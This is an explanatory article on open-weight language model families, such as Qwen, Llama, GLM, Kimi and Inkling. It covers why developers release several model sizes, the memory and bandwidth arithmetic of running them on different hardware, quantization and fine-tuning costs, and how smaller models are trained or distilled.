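# Open-weight model families: why developers release several sizes, and what this means for access to advanced AI

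## What a model family is and how the practice began

A model family is a group of AI models of different sizes that one developer releases in the same generation, with a shared design or training recipe. The smallest may run on a phone, while the largest may need a server full of specialised chips. Families are common among open-weight language models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. One well-known example is Qwen3, which the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba released in 2025 in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) judges it likely to be among the most widely used open-weight suites because of its range of sizes.

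### What the size of a model measures

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. A model's size is the number of parameters it has, so an "8B" model has eight billion. The model processes text as tokens, units that average about three quarters of an English word. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the sequence and runs the computation again, building the answer one token at a time.

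Training sets the parameters. The developer runs the model on a huge body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually come next, and adjusts each parameter slightly to make the right token more probable. The American company Thinking Machines Lab trained its first open-weight model on 45 trillion tokens, according to the company's *Inkling* (2026).

This stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not hold a conversation. In a guide for the European Open Source AI Index, Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) explain that developers then train the base model further, first on examples of people giving instructions and getting answers, and then on examples of helpful replies and of refusals to discuss harmful topics. This further training, or fine-tuning, typically needs only a few million examples and far less computing power than the original training run. Many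 more organisations can therefore adapt a base model than build one, which is a large part of why it matters who publishes base models and in which sizes.

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. The developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference every time anyone uses the model, and a larger model costs more to run.

### Open-weight, open-source and API-only models

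Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the OLMo models, sorts language models by what their developers publish. *Open Language Models*, his lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), defines a model as open-weight if anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Qwen, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM are examples. Lambert reserves the term "open source" for models that also come with their training data and code, so that others can replicate or study the whole process. There are fewer of these, and most come from research groups. They include EleutherAI's Pythia, OLMo from the institute Ai2, and Hugging Face's SmolLM. API-only models such as Claude and GPT run on machines the developer controls, and users send requests over the internet.

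The distinction between open weights and open source is blurry. Lambert's main example is Nemotron, a family of models from the chip company Nvidia, which publishes much but not all of the training data. Licences also blur the distinction, since some developers attach conditions to weights that anyone can download.

A single family can include both open-weight and API-only models. The software developer Simon Willison noted in *Qwen3.5* (2026) that Alibaba introduced the Qwen3.5 family in February 2026 with two models, one with open weights and one proprietary. Calling a family "open" is therefore imprecise unless one also says which members are open.

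### Dense models, mixture-of-experts models and their names

A dense model uses all of its parameters to process each token. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, many layers contain a large number of separate blocks called experts. A small component called a router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the highest-scoring ones.

GLM-5, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in February 2026, is one example. According to Raschka, it has 256 experts, and each token goes to eight of them plus one shared expert that processes every token. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters in total and uses 40 billion of them, or about 5%, per token. That share is somewhat higher than nine experts out of 257 would suggest, because other parts of the network, such as the attention layers that relate tokens to one another, run for every token. Its predecessor, GLM-4.7, had 355 billion parameters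 and used 32 billion per token, so Z.ai roughly doubled the model's size while increasing the parameters used per token by only a quarter.

This is why developers describe an MoE model's size with two numbers instead of the one used for a dense model. The name Qwen4-35B-A3B, for instance, refers to a fourth-generation Qwen model with 35 billion parameters in total and about 3 billion active per token. As a rule of thumb, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, so Qwen4-35B-A3B needs roughly 6 billion operations per token, compared with 54 billion for a dense 27B model. All 35 billion parameters still have to be in memory, because the next token may go to different experts.

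The size in a model's name is a useful but loose guide to its parameter count. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen4-35B-A3B on 4 December 2026, and although the name indicates 35 billion parameters, Qwen's own page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists 57 billion. TrustList's *Qwen4-35B-A3B*, an entry in a software directory, attributes about 20 billion of the difference to "n-gram embeddings", learned values that the model looks up for short runs of tokens, and another 2 billion to a component that predicts several tokens ahead. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) also lists both parts separately from the 35 billion. The download would be more than 50% larger than someone would expect from the name alone.

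Labels such as "Small", "Flash" and "Max" are even less precise. Thinking Machines Lab's first Inkling-Small had 276 billion parameters. Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, has 594 billion, according to the lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026). "Small" here means smaller than another model in the same family, and neither model would fit on an ordinary laptop.

### One family in full

Qwen3.5 shows the spread of sizes better than Qwen's newer generations do. It has eight open-weight models, all of which accept images as well as text, according to *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Binyuan Hui, who works on Qwen, announced the four smallest on Product Hunt and recommended the 0.8B and 2B models for "edge devices" (phones and similar hardware) and the 4B model as a base for lightweight agents.

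| Model | Type | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | dense | 0.8B | 0.8B | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | dense | 2B | 2B | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | dense | 4B | 4B | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | dense | 9B | 9B | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | dense | 27B | 27B | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | MoE | 35B | 3B | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | MoE | 122B | 10B | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | MoE | 397B | 17B | 4% |

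The largest model has about 500 times as many parameters as the smallest, but it uses only about 21 times as many per token. Sorting the rows by computation per token instead of total size would change their order, because the 27B dense model uses more computation than the 397B flagship, and the 35B-A3B model uses less than the 4B one. An MoE model can therefore be harder to store than a smaller dense model without being slower to run.

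Some sets of related models come in only one size. The Canadian company Cohere released Tiny Aya in February 2026 in several versions, including one for South Asian languages and one for West Asian and African languages, all with 3.35 billion parameters. Developers also often publish a base version and a chat version of the same size. Variants like these don't change the range of sizes, which is what matters for access to hardware.

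### From research suites to product lines

The practice has roots in research. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, smallest size first, as a safety precaution, but the clearest case of a family built for research rather than products is Pythia. The non-profit EleutherAI released it in April 2023 in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Lambert describes it as a suite "across sizes for scaling research". EleutherAI trained every size on the same text in the same order, so that researchers could attribute differences in ability to size rather than data.

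Meta had meanwhile released LLaMA in February 2023 in four sizes: 7B, 13B, 33B and 65B. Its aim was instead to get the best possible performance for a given cost of inference, and it trained the small models on far more text than was then usual for their size. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them online about a week later, and hobbyists were soon running the 7B model on their own computers. Llama 3 followed in April 2024 with 8B and 70B models, and Llama 3.1 added a 405B flagship that July. For a time, these three sizes were the standard example of an open family.

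Alibaba then extended its range to smaller models and added more mid-sized ones. Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, came in seven sizes from 500 million to 72 billion parameters. *More, Better Open Source Options*, another DeepLearning.AI article, notes that it was accompanied by separate versions for coding and mathematics. Qwen3 followed in April 2025 with six dense models and two MoE models.

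Meta has replaced its Llama families with a line called Muse. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models has no Llama after July 2024, and its entries for 2026, Kimi K3 and three versions of GLM, are all Chinese. The timeline favours flagships, however, and a list of what people download would look different. Winkler, in *Qwen3.5 family*, found Qwen so prominent among the most popular models on Hugging Face that one could "almost speak of a monoculture". The models that set records are often not the ones people run most, and a developer with a wide range of sizes can compete in both categories.

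### Three ways to release a family

Some developers publish all the sizes at once. Alibaba released all eight Qwen3 models together in April 2025, but it has since released Qwen3.5, Qwen3.8 and Qwen4 in instalments.

In 2026, developers appear more often to spread the sizes over weeks or months. Alibaba, for example, released three very different sizes of Qwen3.8 in a little over three weeks. On 3 August, it made the flagship Qwen3.8-Max available through its cloud service, with 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active, and Quartz (2026) reported that open weights would follow the next week. On 14 August, it released the weights of a dense 27B model; the flagship's weights were already out by then, according to 凤凰网's *阿里开源Qwen3.8-27B，270亿参数模型编程能力超越Qwen3.7-Plus* (2026), a Chinese news report. On 26 August, it released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion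 parameters per token, according to Constantin's *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026).

Developers do not always release the flagship first. Thinking Machines Lab released the 975B Inkling on 15 July 2026 and the much smaller Inkling-Small on 30 July. Its *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) reports that the two perform at about the same level. For the second generation, the lab started with the small model, Inkling 2 Small, on 5 November. It first offered the model only through its own service and planned to publish the weights a week later, once outside testers had finished their safety checks. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash nine days before those of GLM-5.3, according to the dates in Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open-weight models. Nvidia has announced three sizes of Nemotron 4 but has given a date only for the first, Super,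 which is due in early 2027, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达发布Nemotron 4 Super开源模型* (2026).

When a developer releases a family's models at different times, any description of the family needs a date. In early December 2026, Qwen4 had only one open-weight model, which was mid-sized, and its flagship, Qwen4-Max, was proprietary. The family may be quite different by the spring.

Other developers release only one large model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, has a trillion parameters, and Kimi K3, released in July, seems to follow the same pattern. Lambert's timeline of key models lists no smaller K3 model, although it might well have left one out. People can download the weights of such a model just as they can those of Qwen3.5-2B, but few own a machine that could run it. Everyone else has to pay a company that hosts the model or wait for somebody to make a smaller version.

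Moonshot's approach is also cheaper for the developer, which has only one model to train, test and support. Why, then, do Alibaba, Nvidia and others make several models and give most of them away? Who gains access to what, when the version that fits on a phone shares the flagship's family name but has only a small fraction of its parameters?

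## How size determines the hardware a model needs

To run an open-weight model at a useful speed, a machine must hold the weights in memory and read them quickly. Total parameters largely determine how much memory the model needs, while active parameters determine how much the machine reads for each token. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of the memory and an upper limit on the speed.

### Memory for the weights

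Computers store each parameter as a number with a fixed count of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The weights therefore take:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

An 8B model takes 16 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter, a common format for published weights. Quantization stores the same parameters with fewer bits, which shrinks the model to 8 GB at 8 bits and 4 GB at 4 bits. A laptop with 16 GB of memory could not run the 16-bit version alongside its operating system, but it could easily hold the 4-bit version.

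Real files are somewhat larger because quantization software stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights and often keeps the most sensitive layers at a higher precision. In *Llama.cpp*, a set of benchmark results on the hardware maker Radxa's forum, the 4-bit file of Qwen3-30B-A3B takes 18.6 GB. The formula gives 15.3 GB for its 30.5 billion parameters, so the file uses about 4.9 bits per parameter. The program that runs the model also needs some memory. Raschka reports that the 80B Qwen3-Coder-Next, which would take 40 GB at exactly 4 bits, takes 48 GB on disk and 51 GB in memory.

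For an MoE model, the formula requires the total parameter count, including any parts the name leaves out. At 4 bits, all 57 billion parameters of Qwen4-35B-A3B would take 28.5 GB before overhead, not the 17.5 GB its name suggests. That would nearly fill a 32 GB graphics card, but software may be able to keep the n-gram embeddings in the computer's ordinary memory because each token needs only a few of them.

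### Memory for the conversation

A model also needs memory for the text it is working on. In each attention layer, it computes two lists of numbers for every token: a key, which later tokens use to judge how relevant this one is, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. Software saves both in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them at every step. The cache takes:

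bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parallel units within an attention layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. *Memory bandwidth and latency for KV load* (2025), a developer's notes, applies the formula to Llama 3 8B, which has the same dimensions as Llama 3.1 8B: 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128. With two bytes per number, each token adds 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, to the cache. A conversation at Llama 3.1's limit of 131,072 tokens would need a cache of about 17 GB, which is slightly more than the model's weights at 16 bits and more than four times its weights at 4 bits.

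The KV cache grows more slowly with model size than the weights do. For Llama 3.1 70B, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives 327,680 bytes per token, 2.5 times as much as for the 8B model, although the 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters. A small model therefore saves proportionally less memory on long documents than on short questions. Each simultaneous conversation also needs its own cache, whereas all users can share one copy of the weights.

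Newer designs reduce the problem. In Qwen3.5, according to Raschka, three out of every four attention blocks use Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of a growing cache. Only the remaining quarter count as layers in the formula. Kimi K3 has a similar mechanism in 69 of its 93 layers. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models on servers, estimates that the fixed summary in one layer takes about as much memory as a normal cache for a few thousand tokens, so the mechanism saves memory only on longer texts.

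### Why memory bandwidth limits speed

To generate one token, the processor has to read every active weight from memory. It performs only about two operations with each, and modern chips can calculate far faster than they can read. *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) puts the ratio for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, at 590 operations for every byte read when the numbers have 8 bits. For a single user, the processor therefore spends most of its time waiting for weights, and the upper limit on speed is:

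tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

Bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the processor can read from memory, and it limits how fast a model can generate text. This limit falls as a conversation gets longer, because the processor must also read a growing cache.

Two Qwen3 models of nearly the same total size show what this means for dense and MoE designs. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, has 32 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1,792 GB per second. At exactly 4 bits, the figures are:

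| | Qwen3-32B (dense) | Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for weights | 16 GB | 15 GB |
| Weights read per token | 16 GB | 1.5 GB |
| Upper limit on speed | 112 tokens/s | about 1,200 tokens/s |

The two take up similar amounts of memory, but the MoE model's limit is more than ten times as high.

Real speeds are lower, and so is the MoE model's advantage. The AI bench's *What the community has measured* (2026), an unsigned collection of results that users have published, gives 61 tokens per second for Qwen3-32B on an RTX 5090. Its only figure for Qwen3-30B-A3B on that card comes from a test with a very long context, but the slightly larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which also has about 3 billion active parameters, reached 194. That is a little over three times as fast. (An adult reads about five tokens per second, so either model is quick enough for a chat.)

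Other hardware gives similar ratios. On one H100 at 8 bits, *What Broke & Why* (2026) lists 155 tokens per second for the MoE model Qwen3-30B-A3B and 46 for Qwen3-32B, a ratio of 3.4. *Libtt* (2026), which describes software for chips made by Tenstorrent, gives speeds for 8-bit versions of both models in two configurations. The MoE model was 3.8 times as fast in one and 2.5 times as fast in the other.

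Much of the tenfold advantage disappears because both models take several milliseconds per token beyond the ideal time for reading their weights, and this extra time matters much more when the reading time is short. At 194 tokens per second, the MoE model takes about 5.2 milliseconds per token, although reading 1.5 GB of weights on an RTX 5090 should take only 0.8. The dense model takes 16.4 milliseconds, compared with an ideal reading time of 8.9. *llm throughput upper bounds* lists some likely causes of the extra time, including inefficient code, unpacking quantized weights, scheduling and overheating. MoE models have the additional problem that the experts for each token are scattered through memory, as *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) points out. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) also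 found that the number of bytes read did not by itself explain how long MoE models took to serve a single request.

The limit applies to each pass through the weights, and speculative decoding can produce several tokens per pass. A small, fast draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, keeping those it accepts. With this method, vLLM's developers raised Kimi K3's speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 Nvidia GB300 chips. The gain depends on how predictable the text is. In their tests, each step yielded about 4.7 accepted tokens for coding and similar tasks but only 2.6 for creative writing.

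### Prompts and several users

Bandwidth limits how fast a model writes an answer. Reading a prompt is usually limited by the chip's arithmetic speed instead, because the model can process many prompt tokens together and use each weight many times after reading it once. Laptops fall furthest behind here. On the AI bench, a MacBook Pro with Apple's M5 Max chip processes 686 prompt tokens per second with the dense Qwen3.5-27B, while an RTX 5090 processes 2,931 with Qwen3-32B. At those rates, a 20,000-token document would take the MacBook about 29 seconds and the graphics card about 7.

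A server can also process several users' tokens together, reading the weights once for all of them. This works less well for MoE models, since different users' tokens go to different experts. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) gives the expected share of experts that the processor has to read as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^b, where s is the total number of experts divided by the number active per token, and b is the number of tokens in the batch. Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of its 128 experts for each token, so s is 16. With 16 users, the processor would read about 64% of the experts at each step, compared with 6% for one user. The model still needs far less arithmetic than a dense model of the same size, but it loses most of its advantage in how many weights must be read.

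The number of users a card can serve also depends on the software. *Viability and Performance of a Private LLM Server for SMBs* (Khalil, Heilles and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-30B-A3B on one RTX 5090 at about 6.6 bits per parameter. One user got 192 tokens per second, while four users got 47 each, so total output did not rise. The tests used llama.cpp, a program popular for running models at home, and the paper notes that vLLM might give quite different results. On the same card, *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports total output rising from 889 to 1,683 tokens per second as simultaneous requests increased from 16 to 64. A single consumer card can therefore serve a small office, but only with suitable software.

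### When a model does not fit in fast memory

If a model is too large for the graphics card, software can leave part of it in the computer's main memory or on disk. The model will still run, but the slowest storage it uses will limit its speed. *Cacheable by Design?* (Suram, 2026) tested this with Qwen3-235B-A22B on a home computer. The 4-bit file took up 134 GB, but the graphics card had only 8 GB of memory and the computer had another 32 GB, so most of the model's experts stayed on the disk. The card's memory could be read at about 448 GB per second, main memory at about 50 GB per second, and the disk at 2.4 GB per second.

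Each token needed about 12 GB of weights, so reading them all from disk would limit the speed to 0.2 tokens per second. Suram measured 0.13 when starting cold and 0.44 after warming up, presumably because main memory already held some of the experts. The formula gets the scale right, although the paper overstates the match with the measurements by calling it exact. Reaching 10 tokens per second would have required about 50 times the disk's bandwidth. Suram also calculated that keeping recently used experts in fast memory would raise the speed only to about 0.9 tokens per second, at which a 300-word answer would take more than seven minutes.

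Some machines avoid the problem by giving the processor a single large pool of fairly fast memory. According to the AI bench, a MacBook Pro with 128 GB ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B at about 61 tokens per second, using 74 GB. The same type of machine ran the dense Qwen3.5-27B at only 20 tokens per second, although that test used 6 bits instead of 4. The MoE model is more than four times as large but has fewer than half as many active parameters, so MoE models have the clearest advantage on this kind of hardware.

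Nvidia's GH200 offers something similar on a larger scale. It has 96 GB of very fast memory on the graphics chip, with a quick connection to 480 GB of slower memory. In *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200*, Potanin (2026) tested four large open-weight coding models on one such machine over a weekend in April 2026. The paper counts five models because it includes one at two levels of quantization. Potanin kept the experts in the slower memory and the attention layers and cache in the faster memory.

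| Model | Total / active parameters | File size | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-480B, 4-bit | 480B / 35B | 276 GB | about 20 |
| Kimi K2.5, 3-bit | 1T / 32B | 480 GB | 17 |
| GLM-5.1, 4-bit | 754B / 40B | 370 GB | about 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, 4-bit | 671B / 37B | 430 GB | about 14 |
| Kimi K2.5, 4-bit | 1T / 32B | 622 GB | 7.9 |

The speeds in the first four rows are similar, as the formula would suggest for models with 32 to 40 billion active parameters. The last row shows less than half the speed of the 3-bit version. Its file is larger than the machine's 576 GB of memory, so the computer probably had to fetch some of the weights from disk, which would slow it down. Potanin also ran MiniMax M2.7, which has only 10 billion active parameters, at 30 tokens per second.

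The speeds show that a single machine can run a trillion-parameter model for one person. The test provides little evidence about which model is best, because Potanin ran each model only once, on one prompt for an app that counts kangaroos. The 3-bit Kimi K2.5 produced the most complete app, but another attempt or task could easily have changed the order. The test also had only one user at a time, and a coding agent that writes tens of thousands of tokens would need most of an hour at these speeds.

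### What quantization costs in accuracy

Quantizing a model from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values each weight can take from 65,536 to 16. The weights therefore have to be rounded, and the errors add up as the computation passes through the layers. This reduces accuracy more in small models. *An Empirical Study of Qwen3 Quantization* (Zheng et al., 2025) tested quantized Qwen3 models of several sizes on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. With GPTQ, a common method that adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, the 14B model lost about 1% at 4 bits, while the 0.6B model lost about 10%. Losses were much larger at 3 bits and below.

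Quantization favours the larger members of a family, which lose less from it than the smaller ones. A 14B model at 4 bits takes about 7 GB, slightly less than a 4B model at 16 bits, and still performs clearly better. Someone with limited memory will therefore usually do better with a larger model at 4 bits than with a smaller one at full precision. On a phone, however, the models that fit lose the most from quantization.

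The evidence on quantization below 4 bits is mixed. In Potanin's test, the 3-bit version of Kimi K2.5 did at least as well as the 4-bit one, which fits the idea that very large models tolerate more rounding, though a single app is weak evidence. Potanin considers the version that fits on a 256 GB Mac unusable for coding; it uses less than 2 bits per parameter. Studies of quantized models often lack a baseline. Khalil and colleagues, for instance, found that their quantized Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 83% on MMLU, but they did not test the 16-bit version, so their result doesn't measure how much accuracy was lost to quantization.

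Developers can reduce the loss by imitating the rounding during training, so that the weights adapt to it. In *Kimi K3*, the description that comes with the model, Moonshot AI reports that it did this from the first stage of fine-tuning onwards and published the weights in a 4-bit format. Quantization also saves electricity. In one test in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, Qwen3-8B used 239 watt-hours per million tokens at 4 bits and 403 at 16 bits.

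### Why fine-tuning needs more memory

Adapting a model takes much more memory than running it. Training with Adam, the standard algorithm, usually takes 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the 16-bit weight, 2 for its gradient (which gives the direction in which to change the weight), 4 for a more precise 32-bit copy of the weight, and 4 for each of two running averages of past gradients.

Training an 8B model would need 128 GB of memory, 32 times as much as storing it at 4 bits, plus more for intermediate results. For mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the memory needed depends on the total parameter count, so Qwen3-30B-A3B would need nearly 490 GB and Kimi K3 about 45 TB.

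Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the usual way to reduce the memory needed for fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each large matrix, made by multiplying two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, but an addition of rank 16 (the width of the thin matrices) has only 131,072, or 0.8% as many. Only these added weights need the 16 bytes each that training with Adam requires. If the additions total 1% of an 8B model's parameters, they take about 1.3 GB. The frozen weights take another 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 4 GB at 4 bits.

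Dettmers and colleagues combined LoRA with 4-bit frozen weights in *QLoRA* (2023) and fine-tuned a 65B model on a single 48 GB graphics card. Full fine-tuning would have taken more than 780 GB of memory. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that LoRA at common settings fell well short of full fine-tuning at teaching a model programming or mathematics, though it did less damage to the model's other abilities. LoRA is often enough for changing a model's style or adapting it to a narrow task. Deeper changes are easiest with small models, because far more people have the hardware to train all of a small model's weights.

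### What each hardware tier can hold

The table below gives rough limits on model size, based on the memory formula. It assumes 0.6 GB per billion parameters, because 4-bit files use closer to 5 bits per parameter. On phones and ordinary laptops, it reserves half the memory for the operating system and other programs. On other machines, it reserves a quarter, mainly for the cache. Long contexts or many users would lower the limits.

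| Hardware tier | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Current example | Size of example at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 8 GB | about 7B | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.4 GB |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | about 13B | Qwen3.5-9B | 5.4 GB |
| Single consumer GPU | 32 GB | about 40B | Qwen3.8-27B | 16 GB |
| High-memory laptop or workstation | 128 GB | about 160B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 73 GB |
| One server with eight 96 GB GPUs | 768 GB | about 960B | GLM-5.2 (744B) | 450 GB |
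| One server with eight B300 GPUs, or two with eight B200s each | 2.3 TB or more | about 2.9T | Kimi K3 (2.8T) | 1.56 TB |

The boundaries between tiers are not fixed. AI Engineer's *The Desktop Frontier* (2026), a summary of a talk by the developer Ahmad Osman, reports that GLM-5.2 can run either on a server with eight graphics cards or on Nvidia's DGX Station, a powerful workstation that fits under a desk.

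Kimi K3 is close to the limit of what one server can hold. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would take 1.4 TB at exactly 4 bits each, but the cloud company Hyperstack measured the download at 1.56 TB. Eight of Nvidia's B200 chips have slightly too little memory, about 1.5 TB in total. The vLLM developers therefore give 16 as the minimum, and say the model "can barely fit" on a server with eight of the newer B300s. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same number of parameters, which would take about 5.6 TB at 16 bits each (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

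## How developers make the smaller models

A developer can train a small model from scratch, train it to imitate a larger one, cut a trained model down, or build several sizes into a single set of weights. Most recent families combine two or more of these methods.

### Training each size from scratch

The simplest method is to repeat the whole training process for every size. The developer chooses a smaller design, fills it with random weights and trains it on much the same text as the flagship. Meta made Llama 3.1 in this way. A standard estimate of the computation is:

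training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training takes the same two operations per parameter for each token as inference, plus about four more to work out how to change each weight. For an MoE model, only the active parameters count. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens (slightly more for the largest model), which gives:

| Model | Training operations | Share of the flagship's |
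|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 100% |

The 8B model therefore added only about 2% to the computation, but it added nearly 5% to the chip time. Meta's model card lists 1.46 million GPU hours for the 8B model and 30.84 million for the 405B. The chips must have performed fewer operations per hour on the small model.

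*Nemotron Elastic* (Taghibakhshi, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) calls training each size separately "prohibitively expensive" and uses Llama 3.1 as an example. That seems exaggerated for Llama 3.1, because its two smaller models together added less than a fifth to the computation used for the largest. The description is more reasonable for sizes that are close together. Training 9B and 6B models as well as a 12B one, all on the same text, would take more than twice the computation of training the 12B model alone.

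Alibaba trained all eight Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The flagship is an MoE model that uses only 22 billion parameters per token, so by the formula it took about 4.8 × 10^24 operations, while the dense 32B model took 6.9 × 10^24. Together, the seven smaller models needed nearly three times as much computation as the flagship. MoE models usually use chips less efficiently, so the gap in chip time was probably narrower. The smaller models' share of a family's training computation depends on how many there are and whether the flagship is dense.

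Meta could have trained its 8B model for much less. In 2022, DeepMind researchers led by Jordan Hoffmann worked out how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and their answer was about 20 tokens per parameter. People often call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model that they trained to test it. An 8B model would need 160 billion tokens under the rule, and Meta used more than 90 times as many. Qwen3-1.7B had about 21,000 tokens per parameter, roughly a thousand times the Chinchilla figure. (*Bridging the Reasoning Gap in Vietnamese with Small Language Models* (2026) puts the excess at nearly two orders of magnitude, but it is three.)

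Developers ignore the rule because it leaves out the cost of inference. A model that many people will use should be small, even if it takes much more training to reach the same quality. A formula that Epoch AI fitted to the Chinchilla data in 2024 gives a rough idea of the exchange:

loss ≈ 1.82 + 482 ÷ N^0.348 + 2,085 ÷ D^0.366

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the loss measures how badly the model predicts text. By this formula, an 8B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would reach about the same loss as a 33B model trained on 660 billion. The 33B model would take less than a fifth as much computation to train, but about four times as much for every token it generated. After roughly 12 trillion tokens of use, the 8B model would have taken less computation in total, including training. Ten million people using 10,000 tokens a day each would reach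 that point in about four months. The 8B model would also fit on an ordinary laptop at 4 bits per parameter, unlike the 33B model.

These numbers are only a guide, because the models the formula is based on had far fewer tokens per parameter than Llama 3.1 8B. The formula also implies a limit to what more text can do, since it shrinks only the last term. The middle term is about 0.17 for an 8B model, while the last two terms for the 405B model add up to less than 0.08. By this formula, no amount of text would bring the 8B model level with its flagship. Developers can still improve the text and the design from one generation to the next. The Qwen Team found that the base version of Qwen3-8B performed about as well as that of Qwen2.5-14B, after the team had doubled the training text and changed its composition.

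### Distillation

Distillation gives the small model more information per token. In ordinary training, a model is shown only which token came next. In distillation, a larger model (the teacher) also supplies a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the small model (the student) learns to match those probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", the teacher might give Canberra 90% and Sydney 6%. The student then learns that Sydney is a plausible mistake and that most other words are very unlikely.

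He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, write the loss as a weighted sum:

loss = (1 − α) × L_text + α × L_teacher

L_text = −log p_S(actual next token)

L_teacher = Σ p_T(v) × log [p_T(v) ÷ p_S(v)], summed over every token v in the vocabulary

p_T and p_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities, and α sets how much weight the teacher gets. L_teacher is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. It is largest when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher considers likely.

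The sum only makes sense if both models divide text into the same tokens. That is easy within a family. All the Qwen3 models share a tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens), and so do all the Gemma 4 models. In a simpler kind of distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. This doesn't require the teacher's probabilities, so it works between families too.

Google distils during pretraining, the long first stage of training. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) says that Google trained the Gemma 3 models to imitate a more capable teacher from the start, using 12 trillion tokens for the 12B model. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says only that pretraining was "similar" and names no teacher. It also says that Google trained the 12B Gemma 4 model from scratch, which probably means that the weights started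 out random. That would not rule out distillation.

Alibaba pretrained every size of Qwen3 in full and only then distilled the six smallest models, in two phases. In the first phase, the smaller model, called the student, trains on answers written by larger models. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and training moves its probabilities at each token towards those of Qwen3-32B or the 235B flagship. This corrects the student on the kinds of text it produces, including its own mistakes, which a teacher's answers would rarely contain. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the same two phases for the small models in Alibaba's next family of vision models.

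The alternative to the second phase is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes successful attempts more likely. The Qwen Team compared the two on Qwen3-8B, starting from the same partly distilled model and using only mathematics and coding problems:

| | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
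| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the chip time. That figure presumably leaves out the time spent training the teacher models, which Alibaba needed anyway. The report also makes the stronger claim that distillation, unlike reinforcement learning, expands what the student model can do. As evidence, it cites the share of problems the student solved at least once in 64 attempts, which rose from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025. Each AIME has 30 problems, so each increase represents one more problem solved.

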